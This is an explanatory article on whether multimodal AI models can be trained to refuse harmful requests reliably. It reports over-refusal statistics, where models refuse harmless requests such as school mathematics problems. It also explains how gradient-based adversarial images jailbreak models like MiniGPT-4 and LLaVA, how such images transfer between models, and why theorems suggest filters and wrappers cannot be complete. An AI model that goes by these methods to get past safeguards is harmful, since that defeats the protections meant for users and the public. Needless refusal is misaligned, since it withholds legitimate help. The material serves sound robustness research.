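# Can multimodal AI models be made to refuse harmful requests reliably? Limits from the theory of adversarial examples

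## Refusal, image inputs and adversarial examples

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, sound or video as well as text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Their developers train them to refuse requests the developers consider harmful, such as those for an attack plan or a weapon recipe. Refusal is a learned behavior, and learned behaviors in neural networks have a well-documented vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives the wrong response. Researchers have been finding adversarial examples in image-recognition networks since about 2013. In a multimodal chat assistant, an altered picture could cause the model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse.

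Mathematicians and computer scientists have also proved that adversarial examples must exist under certain conditions. Some people think these theorems prove that no training method can make a multimodal model refuse reliably. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one defines a small change, a refusal and "reliably".

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model fresh from its first round of training, on text mostly from the internet, continues whatever text it receives and has no particular habit of refusing. The developer adds the habit afterwards by training on example conversations. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum:

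total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers)

The loss on a pair is high when the model assigns low probability to the desired answer. Training reduces the total loss, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals have in that total.

A high α makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but it also increases over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. Xue and colleagues measured over-refusal on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with its refusals removed. They rewrote the harmful requests in the training data to remove only the harm, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. The model refused 3.63% of these rewritten requests before safety training, 71.37% after training with α = 0.2, and all of them after training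 with α = 1, because it had learned to refuse the wording around the harm as well as the harm itself.

The choice of harmless examples matters as much as the weight. When Xue and colleagues drew them from Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions, the model went from refusing no school mathematics problems to refusing 95.75% of them, while the share of harmful requests it answered on one benchmark fell from 85.71% to 1.36%. With 248 harmless examples matched in wording to the harmful ones, it refused only 0.99% of the mathematics problems and answered 7.95% of the harmful requests. It still refused 59% of the requests in a test set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. (They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases of apology, which is crude, but an effect of this size would survive a better count.)

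Those stock phrases seem to be part of the problem. A typical refusal in the training data consists of an apology and a reason. According to Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, the apologies teach a model to react to surface cues, so that it treats a question about where to shoot a good photo like one about shooting someone. Models they trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe.

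Developers also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy, and let the model reason in writing before it replies. This helps only partly. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, ran 1,000 harmful prompts through four open models and found that the written reasoning was often a "rubber stamp" on the final decision. In the minority of cases where the reasoning turned harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

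With GPT-5, OpenAI dropped the strict choice between complying and refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training that penalises answers for breaking the safety policy, more heavily for worse violations, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. A model trained this way may explain the general principle and withhold the dangerous specifics. Here, that counts as refusing the harmful request because the model doesn't provide the harmful help.

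### How an image reaches the language model

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with one value for red, one for green and one for blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. Researchers usually rescale each value to run from 0 to 1, in steps of 1/255.

A vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors, processes these values before they reach the language model. Many open models use CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. A projection layer then converts the encoder's vectors into the format in which the language model receives tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes the usual two-stage training of LLaVA, an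 open model popular in research. The first stage trains only the projection layer, on pairs of images and texts. The second trains the projection layer and the language model together, on instructions about images.

From that point the picture's vectors and the text's vectors sit in one sequence. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a whole picture takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, another open model. MiniGPT-4's ability to refuse comes from its language model, Vicuna, which learned to refuse from text. MiniGPT-4's builders added vision by attaching the encoder and left Vicuna unchanged, so Vicuna's refusal training never covered vectors from a picture.

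Sound and video also enter through their own encoders. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that an encoder keeps any weaknesses it acquired in earlier training, so an image that misleads the encoder alone can also mislead the whole system.

An attacker has a more direct guide when searching for adversarial images than for adversarial text, because pixel values can change by small amounts. Tokens come from a finite list, and no word lies a hundredth of the way from "open" to "close". Every step from the pixels to the model's output is a smooth calculation, so an attacker can compute how much a slight increase in each of the 150,528 values would raise or lower the probability of a given response. This list of slopes, called the gradient, shows which small changes would help the attack and which would hurt it.

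Computing the gradient requires knowing the model's weights, which a white-box attacker does. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs.

Qi and colleagues also compare the number of possible inputs. The 224 by 224 format allows about 10^362,507 different pictures, while a vocabulary of ten thousand words allows at most 10^128 texts of 32 tokens. But a larger space is not by itself easier to search, and even 10^128 texts are too many to try one by one. The gradient accounts for more of the practical difference between images and text than the counts do. Qi and colleagues say that no theorem guarantees the advantage of images over text, and that better methods for searching text might narrow it.

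### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker's change to the picture is itself a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each value. Write it as δ. Two measures of its size are standard:

- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any one value;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, in whichever norm one has chosen. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move by eight steps out of 255, about 3% of the full range. If every value moves by exactly that much, the ℓ2 length is

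(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2

Dividing by the same 388 converts an ℓ2 budget into a change per value. A budget of 1, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by 1/388, about two-thirds of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A change of 8/255 to each value is therefore a much larger allowance than an ℓ2 radius of 1, although the number is smaller.

The norms also permit different kinds of change. With an ℓ2 budget of 12.2, an attacker could turn about 49 pixels from black to white, using up the budget on some 148 colour values and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids such large changes but allows a faint change to every pixel.

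Small budgets come from research on image classifiers, where the worry was a change that a person would not notice, and they fit refusal less well. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a malicious user, who wants the assistant to misbehave and has no need of stealth, from a malicious third party, who plants an input for an honest user's assistant to read and may need to keep it inconspicuous. A small budget is at least plausible for the third party. Malicious users, however, can upload any picture, so a budget of 8/255 is only an experimental convention in their case, and a guarantee that holds only within it does not cover most of the pictures they could use.

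### Robust refusal as two error rates

The phrase "robust refusal" appears in Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. Mazeika and colleagues score an attack by its success rate, the percentage of test cases in which the model does the harmful thing. A definition fit for comparison with theorems has to be stricter, and it needs two numbers:

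- the worst-case compliance rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one allowed input obtains compliance;
- the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

A harmful request with picture x counts against the model if some picture x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε makes the model comply. A robust refuser is a model whose worst-case compliance rate and over-refusal rate are both close to zero. Both rates matter, because a model that refuses everything has a worst-case compliance rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%. OpenAI also observes that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything".

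A request counts as a failure if even one allowed version of the image makes the model comply. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each pixel value can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10^185,000 versions of a single picture, so nobody can measure the failure rate by testing. A successful attack proves that a harmful version exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none does, so every measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the worst case.

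Companies mostly publish averages over a fixed list of prompts, rather than worst-case rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, with no over-refusal, when a programmer called it without further instructions. On claude.ai, where standing instructions accompany each request, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests, with 0.34% over-refusal. These error rates are low for both harmful and harmless requests, unlike those of the small models that refused school mathematics. But a model with these averages could have a worst-case compliance rate anywhere from under 1% to 100%.

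OpenAI has moved part of its testing closer to the worst case. In one evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. The result can differ greatly from the average success rate per attempt. A model that fails 1% of attempts, independently each time, would pass a test of 100 attempts with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and would almost never pass a test of a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, and a competent attacker learns from failed ones, which probably lowers the model's chance of passing. The test also covers only a finite sample of an enormous set of possible attempts.

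### What researchers found in 2023 and 2024

Carlini and colleagues asked whether models that behave well with ordinary users still do so when someone searches for the worst possible input. By altering images with white-box access to the models, they obtained toxic output in 100% of cases on every open multimodal model they tested. The average ℓ2 length of the changes was between 0.86 and 3.91, but they don't give the pixel scale, so these lengths can't be compared with the 12.2 above. Text-only attacks on Vicuna succeeded in at most 8% of cases.

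Carlini and colleagues concluded that the text attacks did poorly because they were weak, not because refusal was already robust for text. On test cases where they knew that a working text existed, the better of the two attacks missed it almost 90% of the time. They conjectured that improved attacks would succeed on text as well.

They counted an output as toxic if it contained a word from a list, a milder harm than usable help with a crime. Qi and colleagues tested refusal more directly by using 40 harmful instructions and having people judge the answers. A single image, with no value changed by more than 16/255, raised MiniGPT-4's compliance with requests about violence and crime from 50.1% to 80.0%. With the same limit, compliance with requests for attacks on people's identity rose from 26.2% to 61.5%. The model already helped with half of the requests about violence and crime when there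 was no adversarial image, so it had not learned to refuse them very well.

Qi and colleagues also tested a LLaVA built on Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, and this result is more telling because the model had been through much heavier safety training. A white-box attack raised its rate of toxic output from 9.2% to 52.3% on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Images made for MiniGPT-4 raised the rate only to 17.9%, but they required no knowledge of LLaVA's weights. Qi and colleagues add that OpenAI confirmed similar threats in private tests of GPT-4V, its first widely known model with vision, and put mitigations in place.

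These were small or early models whose developers had not trained them against altered images. Malik and colleagues later found that robust training substantially reduced toxic output under such attacks. The early results show that ordinary refusal training does not carry over to adversarial images, but they do not show that other kinds of training would also fail.

### Existence, training and proof

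"Can a multimodal model refuse robustly?" contains at least three questions, and evidence on one of them often passes for evidence on another.

Existence is the mathematical question of whether any rule for turning inputs into responses, however complicated, can keep both error rates near zero for a given budget. If no such rule exists, no trained model can do it. If one exists, that tells us little about what is possible in practice, because the rule might be a lookup table too large to fit in the universe.

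The training question is whether a developer with a realistic amount of data and computing power can find such a rule. The attacks of 2023 and 2024 are evidence on this question. Each shows that a particular training method produced a model that fails, but even a hundred such failures would not prove that every method must fail.

Another question is whether anyone can prove that a particular model's decision cannot change anywhere within the budget. A model could be robust without anyone being able to prove it, and from the outside it would look the same as a fragile model that no competent attacker had yet tried to break. Vicuna's resistance to text attacks was ambiguous in this way. A developer deciding whether to release a model might care about proof almost as much as about the robustness itself.

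Researchers disagree mostly about which of these questions the known theorems answer. The most pessimistic hold that high-dimensional geometry rules out robust refusal. They argue that in a space of 150,528 dimensions, nearly every harmful request is close to an input that gets past any model with even a small error rate, and that no filter placed around the model can catch every case. Others argue that those theorems assume inputs are spread far more evenly than real images are, so a robust model can exist and the failures so far come from training. A third group would rather set aside perfect refusal and aim for guarantees that developers can obtain, such as protection against changes up to a certain size, a known upper limit on the failure rate, or a system that abstains when an input looks unfamiliar.

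## The view that high-dimensional geometry rules out robust refusal

The case for pessimism rests on theorems about classifiers, functions that assign each input to one of several classes. Most of these theorems date from 2018, and none concerns refusal or language models. We can apply them to refusal by holding the text of a request fixed and varying only the picture. Each picture is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which the model divides into a region where it refuses and a region where it complies. If nearly every picture in the refusing region is close to the complying region, an attacker can make the model comply by slightly changing almost any picture it refuses. The theorems give conditions under which every possible classifier has this weakness.

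### The sphere theorem, step by step

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves the simplest version of this result, for inputs on a sphere (the points at distance 1 from the origin in n dimensions). Pictures don't lie on a sphere, but the proof is short and most of the other results reuse its main idea.

The ε-expansion of a set A, written A(ε), consists of A and every point within distance ε of A. If A is the complying region, A(ε) contains exactly the pictures from which an attacker with budget ε can reach compliance. Distance here means the length of the shortest path along the sphere's surface. The ℓ2 distance between two points is the length of the straight line between them, which is never longer than that path, so points within ε of each other along the surface are also within ε in the ℓ2 norm.

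The proof starts from an isoperimetric inequality. In the classical version, a ball has the smallest surface area of any shape with a given volume. In the version for the sphere, if A covers at least half of the sphere, then A(ε) covers at least as much as the ε-expansion of a half sphere. A half sphere is therefore the best shape for a defender, because a more crumpled boundary has more points close to it.

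Next comes the size of that expansion. The ε-expansion of a half sphere covers at least

1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. This approaches 1 quickly because, in many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies near any equator one cares to draw. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, which is 1/388 for a picture. The edge of a half sphere is an equator, and a point's height above it is just one coordinate.

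Let R be the region where the classifier gives the correct label for some class, here "refuse", and suppose that R covers at most half of the sphere. The region outside R then covers at least half, so its ε-expansion is at least as large as the expression above. A point is safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size ε can move it out of R. The safe points therefore lie outside the expansion, and they cover at most √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.

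The inputs in a class need not spread evenly, and they might crowd into the safe part. The density cap U limits how far they can do so. It is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread, so the safe share of the class is at most U times the safe share of the sphere. Therefore

share misclassified or attackable ≥ 1 − U × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

If ε is 0.01 (1% of an input's length) and a class is spread uniformly over the sphere (so U = 1), the guaranteed share in 784 dimensions, the size of a 28 by 28 greyscale image, is 1 − 0.627 × exp(−0.039), or about 40%. In 150,528 dimensions, it is 1 − 0.627 × exp(−7.53), or about 99.97%.

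The 40% guarantee is weaker than the trivial one, because if a class covers the whole sphere and R covers at most half, the classifier already gets at least half of the class wrong with no attacker present. A fairer example is a class spread evenly over one half of the sphere, with U = 2, and a classifier that labels that half perfectly. At 784 dimensions the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. At 150,528 dimensions it is 99.93%, and it counts only correct decisions that a 1% change would overturn. A uniformly mid-grey picture of that size has an ℓ2 length of 194, and a change of 1% of that length, spread evenly, alters each value by little more than one step out of 255.

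The condition that R covers at most half of the space is reasonable for a classifier with a thousand labels, but it can fail for refusal. When the text alone makes a request harmful, a model can refuse it whatever picture comes with it, without affecting how it answers harmless requests. R is then the whole space. The condition is more reasonable when the harm depends on the picture, as when somebody asks for instructions to make the object shown.

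### From the sphere to the cube

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so images are points in an n-dimensional cube. No single shape always grows slowest in the cube, as the half sphere does on the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues therefore use a result about the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in n dimensions, for which the slowest-growing sets are half spaces (everything on one side of a flat cut).

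Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Applying Φ to every coordinate of a Gaussian random point produces a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so this mapping shrinks ℓ2 distances by a factor of at least √(2π). Everything within √(2π) × ε of a set in the Gaussian space lands within ε of the matching set in the cube. For a set A that fills at least half of the cube, the Gaussian inequality then gives

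volume of A(ε) ≥ Φ(√(2π) × ε)

To turn this into a formula without Φ, use the standard estimate that 1 − Φ(z) is less than exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). With z = √(2π) × ε, z²/2 becomes πε² and z√(2π) becomes 2πε. The rest of the argument runs as on the sphere, and the result is

share misclassified or attackable ≥ 1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The original paper prints 2π instead of π in the exponent. The error seems to come from its appendix, where the estimate of the bell curve's tail is missing a factor of one half. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound with π.

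At ε = 1 and U = 1, the guaranteed share is about 99.3%. The bound falls to zero once U passes about 145, so it does not rule out robustness for localised data. With the misprinted exponent, the bound would seem to hold until U was about 3,400. With a larger budget of ε = 12.2, the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every value, it stays above zero until U reaches about 10^204.

The formula does not depend on the dimension n. A budget of 1 gives 99.3% in both 784 and 150,528 dimensions. Spread evenly, that budget changes each value by 1/28 in the smaller space and by only 1/388 in the larger. On this account, higher dimension helps the attacker because the same total distance is spread over more values, so each one changes less.

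Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for attackers who may change up to k values by any amount. The guaranteed share is then 1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n). For a uniform class of 150,528-value pictures, changing about 900 values, or 0.6% of the total, brings the share to 99%.

### Why the bound is weak for ℓ∞ budgets

The cube theorem guarantees almost nothing for ℓ∞ budgets such as 8/255. The formula is the same as for ℓ2, and with ε = 8/255 and U = 1 it gives a lower bound of 1 − 5.06, which is negative. The sharper expression with Φ raises the bound to 53.1%, but in that example the classifier already gets 50% wrong before the attack.

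The proof is correct. Suppose a classifier uses only one colour value and refuses if it is above one half. An attacker can change all 150,528 values by 8/255, but only the change to that one value has any effect. The complying half of the cube therefore grows by 8/255, from 50% to 53.1%, which agrees with the bound. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves a matching result for the standard Gaussian distribution. In the ℓ∞ norm, no set grows more slowly than a half space of the same size cut at right angles to one axis.

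A classifier that adds up all the values and refuses if the total is above average is much easier to attack. The total for a uniformly random picture has a standard deviation of about 112, and changing every value by 8/255 can move it by up to 4,722, so an attacker can change the decision on almost every picture. A useful refuser has to draw on many pixels, so it is probably more like this classifier than the one that uses a single value. But a theorem about all classifiers has to hold for the single-value one too, so its guarantee is weak.

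The ℓ∞ comparison overstates the strength of the guarantee on the sphere. The guarantee looks much stronger there because any change within ε along the surface is also within ε in the ℓ∞ norm, but the sphere's coordinates are typically only about 0.0026 in 150,528 dimensions. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 would therefore let an attacker change each coordinate by nearly four times its usual size.

### From a few mistakes to mistakes nearly everywhere

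A second group of results starts from the mistakes a model already makes. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in 500 dimensions. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but a white-box search still found some. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest mistake found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

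Gilmer and colleagues proved that no model with the same error rate could do much better than this. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. At a 1% error rate, this limit is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. To double the distance, a model would have to cut its errors from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million.

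In the same experiments, a simpler network whose form suited the task learned the boundary exactly when it had an unlimited supply of fresh data, and it had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million points instead, its estimated error rate was about 10^−20, but it still had adversarial examples. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of "errors" that held 1% of the data and lay 6.59 away from an average digit. An ordinary trained network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits evidently doesn't force errors to be as close as they are in trained networks.

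*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to every space with concentration of measure, where nearly every point lies close to any set that fills half of the space. The paper defines α(b) as the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of them. In these spaces α(b) shrinks fast as b grows. For inputs spread uniformly over the cube, α(b) is at most exp(−πb²).

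The proof has two steps. Let E be the set of inputs on which the model errs, and suppose its probability is greater than α(b₁). The first step shows that more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of E. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b₁ from E would make up at least half of the space, and all but at most a share α(b₁) of the space would lie within b₁ of them. E is too big to fit in that remainder, so some point of E would lie within b₁ of an input that is farther than b₁ from E, which is a contradiction. The second step starts from the half of the space near E. All but at most a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₂ of that half, so an attacker who can move an input by b₁ + b₂ can cause an error on all of them.

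This is the most useful of the theorems for a pessimist about refusal. Mahloujifar and colleagues allow E to be any undesired event, so it can be the set of pictures with which a given harmful text obtains compliance. That set no longer has to fill half of the space. For pictures spread uniformly over the 150,528-dimensional cube, the formula gives these distances:

| Share of pictures that obtain compliance | ℓ2 distance that brings 99% of pictures within reach | The same distance as steps out of 255 per value |
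|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 in a million | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 10^100 | 9.8 | 6.4 |

A model could thus refuse a harmful request when it comes with all but one picture in 10^100, and an attacker could still make the model comply by changing almost any starting picture by an ℓ2 distance of at most 12.2.

Another advantage of the theorem is that Mahloujifar and colleagues count an altered input only if the model is wrong about the altered input itself. The sphere and cube results count any change that moves a harmful input out of the refusing region, even one that makes the request harmless. If classes filled the cube, the true boundary between harmful and harmless inputs would also lie close to nearly every harmful input, and a model would be right to comply with inputs on the harmless side.

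Mahloujifar and colleagues assume that inputs come from a concentrated distribution. Many familiar distributions qualify, including any with independent coordinates, if the size of a change is measured by the number of coordinates it alters. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the researchers left open whether photographs are concentrated. Prescott and colleagues later found evidence that standard sets of small images are not concentrated enough to explain the fragility of classifiers trained on them.

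### Smooth generators and random networks

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives an argument that still works if real pictures occupy only a tiny part of the cube, which is an obvious objection to the arguments above. It assumes that a generator produces each image from d random numbers drawn from a bell curve, as many image-making networks do. It also assumes that the generator is smooth, so that a small change to those numbers makes only a small change to the picture. The argument relies on the geometry of the d hidden numbers, so the images may lie on a thin sheet in the space of pixels, with no finite density cap.

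Let L be the most by which the generator can stretch a distance. If no class holds more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images that a change of size η can push into another class is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is 83%. When L is scaled so that pictures have the same average length as their lists of hidden numbers, that length is about √d, so a change of 2L is small by comparison if d is large and L is modest. The generator could also have made the altered picture, so a defender can't dismiss it as something no camera would produce.

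Fawzi and colleagues also proved that accurate classifiers share many of their adversarial examples. If two of them disagree on 1% of images, then for at least 81% of images a single change of size 2L fools both. This suggests that a black-box attacker could prepare a picture on one model and use it to get past another model's refusals.

The bounds Fawzi and colleagues computed for real image sets are less discouraging. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and a generator with 100 hidden numbers, the theorem implies that at least a quarter of images have an adversarial change no longer than 10% of a typical image's length. In practice, changes of 0.2% were enough to alter an adversarially trained network's answer on a quarter of the images. The network was about fifty times more fragile than the theorem requires, so the theorem cannot account for most of its weakness. They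 also note that the theorem covers any way of sorting pictures, including human vision. If people do resist small changes, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many hidden numbers.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves a theorem that makes no assumption about data. It holds for any fixed input and applies to networks with random weights, as they are before training. Suppose the first layer reads all 150,528 values together and every layer treats positive and negative values symmetrically. Then, with a probability of at least 90%, some change of about 2.5% of the input's length flips the sign of the output, unless the output was exactly zero. For networks that scan a picture patch by patch, the guarantee depends on how many values sit at each position. An ordinary colour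 picture has three, which is too few for the theorem to be useful. A pessimist can still conclude that some networks are fragile before training, and that training would have to remove this weakness.

### Forcing a chosen answer

An attacker who gets a model to stop refusing may still not get usable instructions, because the model might answer with nonsense or a description of the picture. The pictures that produce usable instructions may fill a very small part of the cube. The sphere and cube theorems cover only escape from a region, so they leave open whether forcing a chosen output is much harder.

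Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that it need not be. They assume that each of the classifier's output regions fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, however many dimensions the cube has. Their proof first expands the target region until it fills more than half of the cube, which takes an extra distance of about

√(ln(1/V₀)/π)

and then continues as in the untargeted case. With V₀ = 1/100 the extra distance is 1.2. It does not grow with the number of dimensions, whereas the ℓ2 length of a fixed change per value grows with √n. In a large enough picture, choosing the output therefore costs the attacker almost nothing extra.

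If each of a language model's 10^128 possible 32-token replies had an equal share of the cube, the formula would give an extra distance of only 9.7. Reaching 99% of uniformly spread pictures would add 1.2, for a total of 10.9, which is within the budget of 12.2. Almost any picture would then have a neighbour within the budget that produced whichever 32-token reply the attacker chose.

However, nothing guarantees equal shares. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend their assumption for a classifier with a fixed number of classes, which can be accurate only if each class has a fair amount of room. A chat model doesn't need to reserve room for a weapon recipe. If no picture produces the recipe, V₀ is zero for that output and the theorem doesn't apply. The group's own measurements also indicate that real image classes are too localised for the cube bound to guarantee anything. The targeted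 theorem shows that an attacker who can reach some wrong outputs can probably reach the useful ones too, if the useful ones exist somewhere in the cube and the pictures are spread widely enough.

### What a defender of this view concludes about training

If the assumptions hold, the successful attacks of 2023 and 2024 were to be expected and are not evidence of careless training. Changing the training examples, the weight on refusals or the network itself moves the boundary between refusing and complying, but the isoperimetric inequality applies to every such boundary. Adversarial training may move the boundary away from the inputs used in training, but it can't give inputs in general more room than the inequality allows.

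Robustness improves very slowly as a model's error rate falls. On the uniform cube, if a model complies with one picture in a hundred, at least half of all pictures lie within a distance of 1.2 of one it complies with. Doubling that bound would require cutting compliance to one picture in a hundred million. More training therefore adds little protection unless it brings the error rate to zero, or to a level that shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels. Gilmer and colleagues drew the milder conclusion from similar mathematics that defending against small changes would require models that generalise better. The pessimist replies that no developer has come near the accuracy required.

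The developer could also enlarge the refusing region until it fills almost the whole cube, but where the harm depends on the picture, this would drive the over-refusal rate towards 100%. A defender of this view would therefore expect any further training on the full 150,528 numbers to help less than reducing how many numbers the attacker can adjust, for example by compressing pictures before the model sees them.

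## The view that no filter or wrapper can be complete

A wrapper defence changes an input, for example by compressing a picture, before passing it to an unmodified model. A filter can block an input from reaching the model or an answer from reaching the user. Developers like both because they can add or update them without retraining the model.

Several papers argue that no filter or wrapper can be complete, meaning able to stop every harmful input. Most of their arguments don't depend on small changes or high dimension, so they would apply to a malicious user who can upload any picture. But only the theorem on wrappers deals with continuous inputs such as pixel values, while the other arguments treat a prompt as text.

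### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, give every input x a score f(x) for how harmful the model's response to it is. For a picture sent with a fixed harmful text, f could be the probability that the model complies. Inputs that score below a threshold τ are safe, and those that score above it are unsafe. A wrapper is a function D that turns each input x into another input D(x). It might have three desirable properties:

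- continuity: similar inputs get similar rewrites;
- utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe input;
- completeness: f(D(x)) is below τ for every input.

The theorem is that no wrapper has all three. It assumes that f is continuous, that the unprotected model has both safe and unsafe inputs, and that the space of inputs is connected, or all in one piece. Pictures fit these assumptions fairly well. The cube of pixel values is connected, and the probability of a given reply changes smoothly as the pixels change. (Image files store only 256 levels per value, so the theorem strictly applies to an idealised picture.)

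A one-dimensional example contains most of the proof. Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Utility preservation requires D(0.49) = 0.49, D(0.499) = 0.499, D(0.4999) = 0.4999 and so on. Because D is continuous, it can't jump at 0.5, so D(0.5) = 0.5. That input still scores 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete.

The general proof replaces the sequence with two facts about sets. The set of inputs that D leaves unchanged is closed, so it includes its own edge. The safe region is open, so it doesn't include its edge, because f is continuous and all inputs close enough to a safe input are also safe. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe region is neither empty nor the whole space, so it must have an edge point z that lies outside it. The score of z must be exactly τ, since it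 can't be above τ when safe inputs come arbitrarily close to z, and z would be safe if it were below τ. D leaves z unchanged because it leaves the safe inputs near z unchanged and the set of unchanged inputs is closed.

This failure is very small. In the example, a wrapper could leave every x up to 0.5 unchanged and send every larger x to 1 − x. That wrapper is continuous, preserves utility, and maps every unsafe input to a strictly safe one. It fails only at 0.5. If f is the probability of compliance and τ is 1%, the theorem guarantees that some picture obtains compliance with a probability of exactly 1%. A developer who accepts a probability of 0.999% has little reason to worry about that picture.

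Giving up any one of the properties also removes the problem. A wrapper that sends every input to the same safe prompt is continuous and complete but useless, since it amounts to 100% over-refusal. A wrapper that leaves x unchanged below 0.5 and replaces everything else with 0 is complete and preserves utility, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. An ordinary yes-or-no classifier is also discontinuous, because it allows one picture and blocks an almost identical one. Bhatt and colleagues first give input classifiers as an example of what they mean, but later exclude hard blocklists and discrete classifiers. They also exclude output filters, human review, architectural changes and safety training of the model itself.

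Wrappers that alter safe inputs slightly, as a denoiser does to a photograph, are still limited. If the wrapper changes the scores of safe inputs by at most m, some input at the threshold τ still scores at least τ − m after the rewrite. For text, where prompts are separate points with nothing in between, Bhatt and colleagues instead prove by counting that a complete wrapper that preserves utility must give two different prompts the same rewrite. But they acknowledge that any filter that replaces harmful prompts with a harmless one does this by design.

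### When unsafe inputs survive the wrapper

Bhatt and colleagues need an extra condition to show that clearly unsafe inputs get through. Let x be an unsafe input at distance d from the threshold point z, and suppose that the wrapper stretches distances by a factor of at most K. Since the wrapper leaves z fixed, D(x) lies within K × d of z, so the wrapper has moved x by at most (K + 1) × d. If the score changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance along the wrapper's moves, the wrapper can lower the score of x by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. The extra condition is that f(x) exceeds τ by more than this amount. D(x) is then still unsafe, and so are the wrapper's outputs for inputs in a small region around x.

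The score must therefore rise away from z with a slope greater than ℓ(K + 1). A wrapper that leaves safe inputs unchanged has a K of at least 1, so the rise must be more than twice as steep as any fall along the wrapper's moves. The one-dimensional example fails this condition because its slope is 1 and would have to exceed 2. The condition also fails for any wrapper that moves inputs in the direction in which the score changes fastest. It holds only for wrappers that move inputs in directions that are comparatively ineffective at lowering the score.

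Bhatt and colleagues consider a hypothetical wrapper that moves each unsafe input to the nearest safe one. They estimate that Llama 3 8B meets the condition for this wrapper, with a slope of about 5 against a limit of 2. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because their theorem implies that the condition fails for any wrapper that leaves nothing above the threshold, as this one does.

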